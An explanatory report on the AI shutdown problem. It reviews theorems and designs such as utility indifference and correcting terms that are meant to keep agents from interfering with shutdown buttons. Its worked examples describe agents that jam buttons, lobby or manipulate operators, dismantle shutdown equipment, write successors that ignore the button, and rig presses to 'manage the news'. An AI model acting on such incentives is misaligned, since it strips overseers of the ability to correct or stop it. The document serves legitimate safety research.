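# Impossibility theorems for the shutdown problem and the preference conditions that avoid them

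## The shutdown problem and the terms it is stated in

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent here is a computer system, with or without a robot body, that chooses actions to pursue a goal. The button stands for any signal that makes the system shut down at once. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues first set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), and the three-part version above is from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024). Much of the research consists of proofs that agents meeting quite ordinary conditions of rational choice will often try to influence whether their shutdown buttons are pressed. These proofs draw on decision theory, the study of how an agent's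 beliefs and preferences bear on its choices.

Most software raises no such difficulty. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, does not know that people could switch it off and cannot stop them, so whether it keeps running depends only on them. Thornley contrasts it with an agent that knows about its off-switch and has some power over it. Such an agent might disable the switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to another server or block access to its power supply. The problem would be solved if the button always worked, humans always controlled it and the agent always responded to it. The hard part is getting a capable agent to leave the button working and under human control. An agent is "shutdownable" if it shuts down when its operators want it to and does not try to influence whether anyone presses the button.

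The problem would be trivial if the agent did not have to be competent, since a program that does nothing would not interfere with shutdown. Competence also matters in practice, because if the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may build useful agents that are not shutdownable.

The reason for the ban on *causing* the press is less obvious. Soares and colleagues justify it with the case of an agent that wants to be off but cannot reach its own button. Since people press the button when the agent misbehaves, it might deliberately do harm to make them press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this part of the clause, because an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The formal models mostly record how an action changes the probability of a press, which is not enough to distinguish an honest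 warning from a staged disaster. Soares and colleagues concede a similar point about actions that reduce the chance of a press. An agent that takes extra care over the safety of a system it is building may reassure its programmers, and so make a press less likely, without manipulating anyone.

### Why an agent may have a reason to stay on

An agent that has stopped running can do nothing more for its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that wants to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to keep running, even if nobody built in a survival instinct. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, counted self-preservation among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put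 the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, including staying in operation, would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

That "therefore" has drawn most of the criticism. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his ends, but that he is very unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth what he would have to give up. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same point about robbing a bank. The money would be useful to him, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An artificial agent may also have several goals,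 and one of them may be respect for what people want.

Gallow also tests the thesis formally. He supposes an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds some bias toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward acts that leave more choices open later. He finds no better than even odds that the desires would favor survival as such.

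The scope of this result depends on the assumption that an agent's desires are drawn at random, which Gallow grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. Developers do not choose desires at random. They train agents to finish tasks, and most tasks take time, so an agent that cares about finishing has a reason to keep running. The informal argument therefore seems sound, but it shows only that a great many useful goals supply *a* reason to avoid shutdown. Whether the agent acts on that reason depends on what it would lose by resisting and what else it values. A designer who could be sure what the agent would do would have no shutdown problem. An agent that reliably did what people wanted would also stop when they wanted it to, but Thornley doubts that designers can count on building one, because human preferences are complex and deep learning is a vast process of trial and error whose results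 even the engineers understand poorly.

### The wider demand for corrigibility

Shutdown is only one form of correction. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four demands as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
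3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

A shutdownable agent can fail several of these. It might leave its shutdown button alone but let the wiring corrode, or write a successor program that has no button. It might also resist being modified. Suppose an agent's goal is U and it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, U\*. Changing its goal to U\* would usually be bad for achieving U, so even though the agent knows what the programmers intended, by default it has a reason to prevent the change, and perhaps to let them believe that its goal was U\* all along.

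The 2015 paper studies shutdown because it is a crude kind of correction and therefore easy to model. Its formulas were not expected to be used with a literal button. The paper's version of the shutdown problem is still broader than Thornley's. It has five requirements. The three-clause problem covers four of them, since the paper lists preventing and causing the press separately, and the fifth is that any new agents the system builds must also obey shutdown commands. Usage has since drifted, and Nayebi (2026) restates five requirements from the same paper as the definition of corrigibility itself. In this report, "corrigible" keeps the wide sense of the four demands, and "shutdownable" has the narrow sense.

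Soares and colleagues also argue that a good design would leave the agent with no incentive to look for ways around its restraints. An agent that looks and fails to find any does not meet their standard. They remark that if a toaster design is going to burn the bread, the next step is not to add a refrigerating element.

### Trajectories, lotteries and expected utility

Proving anything about incentives requires a model of choice. In the usual model, the world is in some state at each timestep, and the agent takes an action. A "trajectory" is a full sequence of states and actions, from the agent's start to its shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests thinking of a trajectory as one possible life of the agent. Its "trajectory-length" is the number of timesteps before shutdown.

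Agents seldom know which trajectory an action will lead to, so they choose between "lotteries", which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believed its shutdown button was fake would assign zero probability to a press working, and would see no reason to prevent one. The notation pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

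An agent maximises expected utility if there is some function u, giving each trajectory a number, such that the agent always picks the lottery with the highest average of u, each trajectory weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u(t₁) + p₂u(t₂) + …

Suppose a parcel-sorting agent's utility is the number of batches it sorts. It will sort 10 more batches if it runs to the end of the day, but only 2 if someone presses the shutdown button at noon, and it believes the chance of a press is 0.3. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6. If the agent could jam the button for certain in the time it takes to sort one batch, jamming would have a utility of 9, so it would jam the button. If it instead put the chance of a press at 0.1, leaving the button alone would have an expected utility of 9.2, and it would keep sorting. The two options are equally good when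 the chance of a press is one in eight. This illustrates Gallow's complaint about costs: the agent has a reason to resist at any chance of a press above zero, but below one in eight that reason doesn't justify losing a batch.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences over them satisfy four axioms. An agent "weakly prefers" X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y.

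- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z ranks exactly level with Y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which the agent prefers.

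The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Doubling every utility, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change the agent's preferences. This matters when a designer tries to combine two utility functions.

### Two ways to lack a preference

Completeness, one of the four axioms, excludes the pattern of preferences in Thornley's ice cream example. A customer has no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

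No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because pistachio would have to equal both plain mint and mint with chips, while mint with chips would have to be higher than plain mint. Yet the customer's preferences don't seem odd. Pistachio and mint are good in different ways, and adding a few chocolate chips to the mint does not settle which is better.

Decision theorists call this kind of lack of preference a "preferential gap". An improved version of an option is a "sweetening", and a worsened version is a "souring". A preferential gap is insensitive to some sweetening or souring, meaning that the agent still lacks a preference when that version replaces the original option. Indifference is sensitive to every sweetening and souring. For example, someone indifferent between two identical tubs of pistachio will prefer whichever one comes with an extra spoonful, however small.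 Completeness requires that the agent have no preferential gaps, so it is indifferent whenever it lacks a preference.

Gaps can be narrow or wide. Thornley's customer would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, so making one option sufficiently worse closes that gap. A gap that no improvement or worsening could close would be stranger, though Thornley sees no reason to suppose that gaps have a maximum size.

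The same reasoning applies when the options are a short trajectory and a long one instead of two flavours. If the parcel-sorting agent is indifferent between them, adding one more batch to the long trajectory is enough to make the agent prefer it, which may give the agent a reason to jam the button. If the agent has a wide preferential gap between them, the extra batch does not create that preference. Thornley's later proposal, under which agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, depends on this difference.

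### Preference as a pattern of choice

The later work defines an agent's preferences by how it would choose, regardless of how it feels about the options or which it judges better, so even a parcel sorter can have preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) and Thornley's 2025 paper, an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X every time in choices between the two, and it lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them at random.

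Decision theorists have long used this definition, and it is based on behaviour, which is what matters for safety. Thornley and colleagues add that it agrees with how people talk about each other, since someone who picks X 60 per cent of the time does not seem to have a settled preference for it. It agrees less well when the agent picks one option almost every time. An agent that picked X in 99 choices out of 100 would still lack a preference under the definition, but few people would say that a friend who ordered pistachio that often had no preference for it.

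An indifferent agent and an agent with a preferential gap may both choose at random, so random choice alone does not distinguish them. To tell them apart, one has to sweeten one option and offer the choice again. If the agent now takes the sweetened option every time, its behavior fits indifference. If it still chooses at random, it had a gap. Some theorists hold instead that an agent with a gap sticks with whatever it already has, but Thornley objects that some choices have no obvious status quo.

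In the 2024 paper on the shutdown problem, Thornley instead takes weak preference as basic and uses it to define indifference and gaps. An agent is indifferent between two options if it weakly prefers each to the other, and has a gap between them if it weakly prefers neither. He also assumes that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available one. On either approach, operators can expect the agent to act reliably on its preferences about shutdown.

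### What an impossibility theorem is good for

The theorems in this field all show that any agent that satisfies certain conditions will, in certain situations, try to influence its shutdown button. An agent that is sure to leave the button alone in those situations must therefore violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley, who proves three such theorems, concludes that nobody should be more confident that an agent will leave the button alone than that it violates at least one condition. For example, an engineer who is 60 per cent sure that an agent violates a condition should be at most 60 per cent sure that it will leave the button alone.

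The result is discouraging, but it gives a list of conditions to examine for a solution. For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help to keep the agent shutdownable. On a quick look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. Violating a condition is necessary for shutdownability but far from sufficient. For example, an agent with circular preferences violates Transitivity, but that by itself gives the agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone.

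## Utility indifference and the 2015 corrigibility model

The earliest theorems about shutdown buttons concern agents that maximise expected utility, and so satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Such an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs and its utility function. Designers would rather not give a powerful system false beliefs, so they are left to shape its behaviour through its utility function. Soares and colleagues asked whether any utility function would make an agent obey its shutdown button without giving it a reason to interfere with the button.

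*Utility indifference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, argues that a shutdown routine written separately from the utility function would fail in an agent that can edit its own code. An agent that cares only about making paperclips will work out that the routine leads to fewer paperclips and remove it. It will keep the routine only if its own goals favour shutting down after the shutdown button is pressed.

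### The three-step model

In the 2015 model, the agent takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent makes an observation, which includes whether they pressed the button, and takes a second action, a₂. For each first action, the agent assigns a probability to each possible observation, so it can work out how its first action affects the chance of a press.

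The model starts with two utility functions. The normal function, N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. They want a shutdown button because N may contain mistakes. The shutdown function, S, assigns a high value to shutting down. The task is to combine N and S into one function, U, that meets the paper's five demands: the agent must (1) shut down after the button is pressed, (2) have no incentive to prevent a press, (3) have no incentive to cause one, (4) build new agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and (5) otherwise maximise N.

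The obvious way to combine N and S is to let U equal N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. In the simplest case, S is a fixed number c if the agent shuts down and some lower number if it doesn't. This meets the first demand, because shutting down is the best the agent can do after a press. The problem is how the agent behaves before the press.

Suppose that an agent values normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 3. If the chance of a shutdown button press is 0.5, the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. If it can cut that chance to 0.1, its expected utility rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3. The agent therefore has a reason to interfere with the button, and would give up to 2.8 units of expected utility to do so.

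The scale of S affects the agent's choices only when the designer combines S with N, because the agent then compares futures in which the shutdown button is pressed with futures in which it is not.

### Incentives to prevent or cause a press

The paper's first two theorems generalise the example. Consider a default action that leaves the button alone, and a manipulative action that makes a press less likely but has some cost according to N. Say that manipulating the programmers takes effort, and reduces the value of normal operation from 10 to 9. The agent will prefer manipulation when

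0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c > 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c,

which is true whenever c is below 7.75. Theorem 1 states that there is always a threshold of this kind. If the two actions are worth v and v′ when no press comes, and the probabilities of no press are q for the default and q′ for manipulation, the threshold is (q′v′ − qv) / (q′ − q). Below it, the agent pays to prevent the press.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. Suppose that another action raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 and also lowers the payoff without a press from 10 to 9. The agent will prefer this action when 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c is more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, which is true whenever c is above 10.25. The ban on causing a press is meant to exclude agents like this, which prefer to have their button pressed.

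For values of c between 7.75 and 10.25, either kind of manipulation would lose the agent more utility than it gained. Soares and colleagues note that when manipulation carries a large utility penalty, a shutdown value near the value of normal operation may be good enough. But the safe range shrinks as the penalty falls. If each manipulative action reduces utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025, and if there is no penalty, c has to be exactly 10. A very capable agent would presumably find ways to manipulate people with little loss of utility, so a rough match would be least reliable in the agents that cause the most concern.

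An exact match would not last long anyway. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent between shutdown and normal operation and then wins the lottery. It now expects much more from normal operation than from shutdown, so it has a reason to protect itself. An agent that suffers a large loss may instead try to get someone to press the button so that it receives the shutdown value. The shutdown value therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

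### Armstrong's original proposal

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already suggested a way to do this in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it was turning against people. An AI that knew about this would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong argued that if the AI were indifferent to the explosion, it would most likely skip that step, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

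Armstrong wanted a way to create this indifference that would work on a utility function too complicated for anyone to understand. Giving destruction the same utility as a successful rebellion would not meet this requirement, because the designers would need to know how much utility the AI assigned to rebellion. If they knew that, they could simply give rebellion a very low utility instead.

The method uses a chance event, X, with two possible outcomes. In the later version of the story, in Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, the button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, and at some point on the wire a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers make a block extremely unlikely, so in practice the button works. They then adjust the AI's utility function so that, for any given history up to that event, the AI expects the same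 utility from both outcomes. If u is the original utility function, the adjusted value of a world in which the signal gets through is

u − (average u if the signal gets through) + (average u if the signal is blocked),

where both averages cover only worlds that have the same history up to the random event. Worlds in which the signal is blocked keep their original value. For example, if carrying on from some point would be worth 10 on average and shutting down would be worth 3, the adjustment adds 7 to every world in which the signal gets through. The 2010 report includes a proof that an agent with this utility function will make the same decisions before the event however likely each outcome is.

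Armstrong recommended using a quantum measurement as the random event, because the agent cannot change its probability and the calculation stays well defined. If the agent could work out in advance that a block was impossible, it would have to average over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero.

He was less sure that the adjustment would survive in an AI that redesigns itself. He thought an AI with an indifferent utility function would probably replace it only with another indifferent one, but another agent might, for example, threaten to blow up any AI that was indifferent in this way. The AI might also raise the value it placed on rebellion in worlds where the random event never takes place, which would defeat the purpose of the adjustment while leaving it in place.

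### Deriving the correcting term

Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, used a variation of this idea in their three-step model. They left out the random event on the wire and applied the adjustment to the button press itself. The utility function U equals N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where f(a₁) is a correcting term that depends on the agent's first action.

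To find f, one requires that the agent expects the same utility in both cases, whatever its first action:

E[N | no press; a₁] = E[S + f(a₁) | press; a₁].

Here E[N | no press; a₁] is the average of N over the futures in which the agent takes the action a₁ and no press follows. Since f(a₁) is the same number in every future that follows a₁, it can come out of the average on the right, which gives

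f(a₁) = E[N | no press; a₁] − E[S | press; a₁].

The first part is a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have achieved without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second part is a penalty that cancels what the agent expects to get from shutdown, so it has no reason to cause one. In the example, the correction is 10 − 3 = 7. Shutdown is then worth 3 + 7 = 10, and the agent expects 10 whether the chance of a press is 0.5 or 0.1.

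The correction f can be calculated even though it depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. The correction adds the same amount to every possible second action, so it cannot change which of them is best. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever S ranks highest, and one can work that out before calculating f. The same argument proves Theorem 3, that an agent that observes a press takes the action that is best according to S, and so shuts down.

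Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Since the two cases have equal expected utility, the overall expected utility of a first action is E[N | no press; a₁], and the chance of a press does not affect it. If the manipulative action in the example reduces the value of normal operation to 9, the correction after that action is 9 − 3 = 6, and the agent expects 9 from manipulating and 10 from leaving the button alone. It will not give up any expected utility just to change the chance of a press. If manipulation does not reduce expected utility, though, the agent has no preference either way, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will refrain.

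Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. Until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a maximiser of N that is certain nobody will. Armstrong had considered giving an AI this belief directly, but rejected the idea because "nobody will ever press the button" is hard to define in basic terms and because a false belief in a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. Under utility indifference, the agent's beliefs stay accurate, and it may know that a press is coming, but it doesn't plan for one.

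In his 2015 paper, Armstrong extended the method from shutdown to changes of goal. When the agent switches utility functions, a similar correction subtracts the utility it expects under the new function and adds what it would have expected under the old one. Suppose the agent can gain 5 units for its present goal today or 6 units next week, and it knows that its programmers will give it a different goal tomorrow. The agent will wait, even though it will have the new goal by next week and never collect the 6 units, because it plans as if the change were not going to happen. Armstrong proved this as a step toward his main theorem and regarded it as the intended behaviour.

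### Neglecting the button and its successors

An agent that does not plan for a press of the shutdown button has no reason to prepare for one. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an introduction to the 2015 paper, uses a casino game to explain why. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant tops up the blue box until it matches the red one. The player should put all the money in the red box, since the attendant will add the same amount to the blue box.

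The correction adjusts the value of shutdown to match the value of normal operation, so the agent gains nothing by making shutdown go well. Suppose the agent controls a fleet of drones around the world, and its designers want it to land them before it switches itself off. They can write the shutdown utility function, S, so that a careful shutdown scores much higher than one in which the drones fall out of the sky. But if preparing for a careful shutdown takes any effort that could go toward the normal utility function, N, the agent won't make that effort.

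Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to run a construction project and has to write the software for the heavy machinery. It could write software that brings the machines to a safe halt when somebody presses the shutdown button. Say that this software would take slightly longer to write, so that the project would be worth 9.99 instead of 10. Say also that, if a press comes, S gives a value of 3 when the machines stop and −1,000 when they keep running. The results are as follows:

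| | N without a press | S after a press | Correction | Corrected value after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that stop | 9.99 | 3 | 6.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines that keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. S contains an enormous penalty for doing this, but the correction cancels the penalty and adds another 0.01. By Theorem 6, the agent will do this however small the gain under N and however large the loss under S. The same applies to any program the agent writes, any hardware it acquires and any change it makes to its own code.

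Arbital traces the failure to the minus sign in front of S and concludes "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". When the agent does something that would ruin a future shutdown, E[S | press; a₁] falls and the correction rises by the same amount. The designers could avoid this by calculating the correction only once, but the shutdown value would soon be out of date. If the agent instead updates the correction but judges its future choices by the correction's current value, it will disapprove of what its later versions will do and may want to change those versions.

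The agent might also take the button apart. Armstrong pointed out in his 2015 paper that an indifferent AI may dismantle the shutdown equipment if it needs raw materials, and that indifference must therefore be combined with "more active measures". *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar case where the agent finds another use for the button's physical or computational resources and gains slightly by avoiding the button. In both examples, the agent has no preference against being turned off, but its operators would still end up without a working button.

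Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's remark about raw materials. In a footnote to the same paper, he also concedes that the agent might not be motivated to preserve the mechanism that updates its values, or might create subagents without it, though he thought a small tweak might solve the problem.

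The failure is hard to remove because it follows from the fifth demand, read as requiring the agent to act exactly like a maximiser of N until someone presses the button. A maximiser of N would take the extra 0.01 whatever its value under S, so the agent must take it too. Soares and colleagues conclude that this reading of the fifth demand directly conflicts with the fourth, that the agent should build only successors that obey shutdown commands.

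### Managing the news

Theorem 4 shows that the agent will not give up anything to change the chance of a button press. But the agent might still interfere with the button, because it can also change *which* futures contain a press.

Suppose the agent is waiting for the result of a coin toss. According to N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. The agent can watch the coin, or it can first build a mechanical arm that will press the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it only watches, the average of N over futures without a press is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the coin lands heads in every future without a press, so the average is 10. The correction makes the futures with a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its corrected expectation from 5 to 10.

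The coin is still just as likely to land tails. The agent has not improved its prospects according to N, and it now shuts down in half of all futures. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The agent arranges in advance for the button to be pressed if the news is bad, and acts as if that prevented the bad news.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* gives a milder example of the same incentive. A casino attendant secretly tosses a coin and puts $100 in a blue box if it lands heads, or nothing if it lands tails. The player gets the blue box unless someone presses a button, which gives the player a red box instead. To keep the player indifferent, the attendant puts $50 in the red box. Then he reveals the coin. A player who sees tails will want to press the button, and one who sees heads will want to stop anyone else from pressing it. By pressing only on tails, the player can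 expect $75 instead of $50. The agent with the arm does better still, because the correction that compensates it for a press is not fixed. The correction rises once the arm is in place, because every future without a press is then a good one.

The initial probability of a press also doesn't matter. Suppose the programmers were going to press the button with probability 0.5 regardless of the coin, and the agent found a way to make them press it only on tails. The corrected expectation would double, but the probability of a press would still be 0.5, so a safety test that measured only that probability would not detect the change.

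The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 1,000 according to N, and is otherwise worth nothing. An ordinary maximiser of N would value the ticket at 0.001. If the agent can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, its corrected expectation is 1,000, so it would give up a guaranteed 10 for the ticket.

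Conversely, if an arm already presses the button on heads, the agent will want to remove it, because with the arm in place, every future without a press is a bad one. Soares and colleagues suggest a more worrying version, in which the programmers tend to shut the agent down whenever an outcome scores very highly under N. Since N may be mistaken, that could be when a shutdown is most needed. The agent would then have an incentive to change the programmers to remove this tendency. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events go badly, so that someone else will press the button.

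A simpler design has much the same flaw. Instead of correcting the shutdown value, designers could have the agent calculate expected utility as though the chance of a press were always 25 per cent. The real chance doesn't enter the calculation, so the agent seems to have no reason to change it. Arbital's example is an asteroid that is 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Because it treats the chance of a press as fixed, it then acts as though the chance of an impact had fallen to 25 per cent.

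Armstrong's random event on the wire prevents the trick with the arm. His correction compares a world in which the signal gets through with worlds that have the same history up to that point, including the result of the coin toss. If the arm presses the button on tails, the agent gets the value of carrying on after tails, which is 0, and its expected utility stays at 5. To gain from the trick, the agent would have to tie the coin to the random event, which it presumably can't do if that event is a quantum measurement. The trick works in the 2015 version because the compensation after tails comes from an average over all futures without a press, and the agent can choose which futures those are.

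But in Armstrong's version, as Soares and colleagues briefly note, the agent still acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and may accept bad gambles. Suppose that someone has pressed the button, that the signal has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through, and that the agent can still place a bet that wins 1 unit if the signal is blocked and loses 1,000 if it gets through. The correction cancels the loss, so the agent takes the bet. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later treated this pattern as a technique in its own right, called "effective disbelief". They compare such an agent to one that gets the same reward on heads whatever it does, and would therefore bet on tails at any odds.

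### The demands left unmet

"Corrigibility" concludes that utility indifference clearly meets one of the five demands, that the agent shut down after a press. The agent also maximises N otherwise, but only on one interpretation of "otherwise", and the paper considers even this to come about in an undesirable way. The agent will not sacrifice utility simply to prevent or cause a press, but managing the news gives it incentives to do both, so it does not meet the second and third demands. It does not meet the fourth, about new agents, at all.

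Soares and colleagues were more hopeful about solving the problem of managing the news than about meeting the fourth demand. They drew a comparison with evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had taken them. The philosopher David Lewis had criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Critics of the theory usually prefer to judge an action by what it would cause, and Soares and colleagues thought that a correction based on such counterfactuals might remove the problem. Several later designs try this.

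They saw no easy way to make the method meet the demand to preserve shutdown behaviour, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method. Later work tends to handle this demand separately. For example, the design in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) meets the other four demands directly but needs an extension to cover new agents.

It is unclear how much effort the fourth demand should require. An agent that ignores its successors' shutdown behaviour is unsafe, but one that must preserve it above all else might use huge resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A reasonable amount of effort lies somewhere in between, but the paper contains no rule for finding it.

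All of this takes the shutdown function S for granted, which the authors admit is unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the outside world can save itself to disk and turn off the power. Shutdown is harder for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, and if the agent has to take down what it has built, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the button is pressed.

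These results do not prove that no utility function could work. The first two theorems concern a shutdown value that is too low or too high, and the sixth concerns one correction. Soares and colleagues say only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of N and S will meet all five demands. Thornley adds that the theorems apply only to agents that can be represented as maximising expected utility, and that they show incentives to manipulate the button, but not when an agent would act on them. Soares and colleagues considered that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation, but they did not know what could replace it.

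## Later designs that build on indifference

The 2015 correcting term lets an agent manage the news and gives it no reason to keep its shutdown behaviour intact. Three later designs keep utility maximisation and try to fix one or both of these failures. A small decision problem, adapted from the car factory in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), makes them easier to compare.

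An agent runs a factory for one day. At noon the operators may press the shutdown button, which closes the factory for the afternoon. Before work starts, the agent picks one of three plans:

| Plan | Morning profit | Afternoon profit without a press | Chance of a press | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Lobby the operators not to press | 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 18 |
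| Build a faster assembly line | 4 | 20 | 0.5 | 14 |

An agent that maximises expected profit will lobby. The faster line comes last, because half the time nobody will use it.

The factory also has an emergency brake, which will fail during the morning unless the agent spends 1 unit on repairs. Closing the factory without a working brake is dangerous, so the shutdown function, S, gives that outcome a value of −1,000. An agent with no correcting term would make the repair because someone might press the shutdown button, but an agent with the 2015 correction would not.

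### Three kinds of indifference

Armstrong and O'Rourke distinguish three aims that earlier work had all called "indifference". The first is a reward that depends on some event without giving the agent a reason to influence it. The second is "effective disbelief", where the agent acts as if an event could never happen. The third is a "seamless transition" from one reward function to another.

Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. It hands out wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are adults, and two thirds of all visitors look their age. Staff check the ID of one visitor in a hundred and correct any mistake. The robot loses 1 point for each mistake they catch and for each ID it asks to see. It gains 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for each drink to someone without.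 It can expect about 0.5 points per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it does the latter.

One remedy is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. That depends only on the visitor's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. But the real wristband then no longer controls what the robot does. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against this method where people need control over the agent in the actual world, which is the purpose of a shutdown button.

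Their alternative is to count the drinks reward only for visitors whose ID the staff have checked. The robot usually can't tell which visitors these are and can't affect who gets checked. Checked visitors always have the correct wristbands, so the robot does best by serving anyone who has a wristband, and it still has no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent whose reward is constant whenever an event happens behaves as if it believed the event were impossible, a property called effective disbelief, provided that the agent cannot change the event's probability. An agent's actions can affect whether people press a shutdown button, so a fixed reward for shutdown would bring back the thresholds of the first two 2015 theorems.

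Seamless transition suits the factory best. It uses the kind of correction that Armstrong had already proposed for changes of goal. Just after the agent switches from a reward function R to a new one, R′, it receives a corrective reward:

C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

Here V\*(R) is the most reward the agent could still have expected under R from its present position, and V(R′) is the reward it now expects under R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, with this correction, the agent acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it. Armstrong (2017) had suggested in *Indifference and compensatory rewards* that all the indifference results can be seen as corrections of this form.

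Their theorem takes the time of the change as given. To apply the method to the factory, the designers would give the agent the correction at noon if someone presses the button. The agent then expects the full value of the afternoon either way. Working normally is worth 20, lobbying 19 and building the faster line 24, so the agent no longer lobbies but does build the line.

The method also stops the agent from managing the news, because V\*(R) starts from the position the agent has actually reached, including the result of any coin toss. Armstrong's random event on the wire prevents it for the same reason.

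The agent still won't repair the brake, because the correction makes up for a bad shutdown. It also has no reason to protect the correction itself, since, as Armstrong and O'Rourke admit, deleting C would not change its expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than all of V(R′), which gives the agent a small stake in what happens after the change, but also a small reason to influence whether the change happens.

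### Holtman's agent and its own reward function

Holtman uses nearly the same correction and applies it whenever the button is pressed, even if the agent can influence the timing. In the full version of the car factory, the agent makes ten cars in each of 25 timesteps. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. After the sixth step, the public will press the button to stop petrol car production, but the agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

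In the simulations, the uncorrected agent lobbied to delay the button press whenever it had any lobbying power, and when it had a lot, the press never happened. The corrected agent did not lobby at any of the levels tested. The 2015 correction failed here because the agent was certain that the button would be pressed, which left the average over futures without a press undefined. When Holtman set that average to zero, the agent lobbied for delay.

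Holtman also simulated the gamble with the mechanical arm. The agent could bet one step's production on double or nothing, and the arm would press the button if the agent lost. Under the 2015 correction, the agent took the bet even with a 30 per cent chance of winning. Under the new one, it refused any bet with less than an even chance. At better odds it accepted the bet, arm included, because the arm did not reduce its expected utility.

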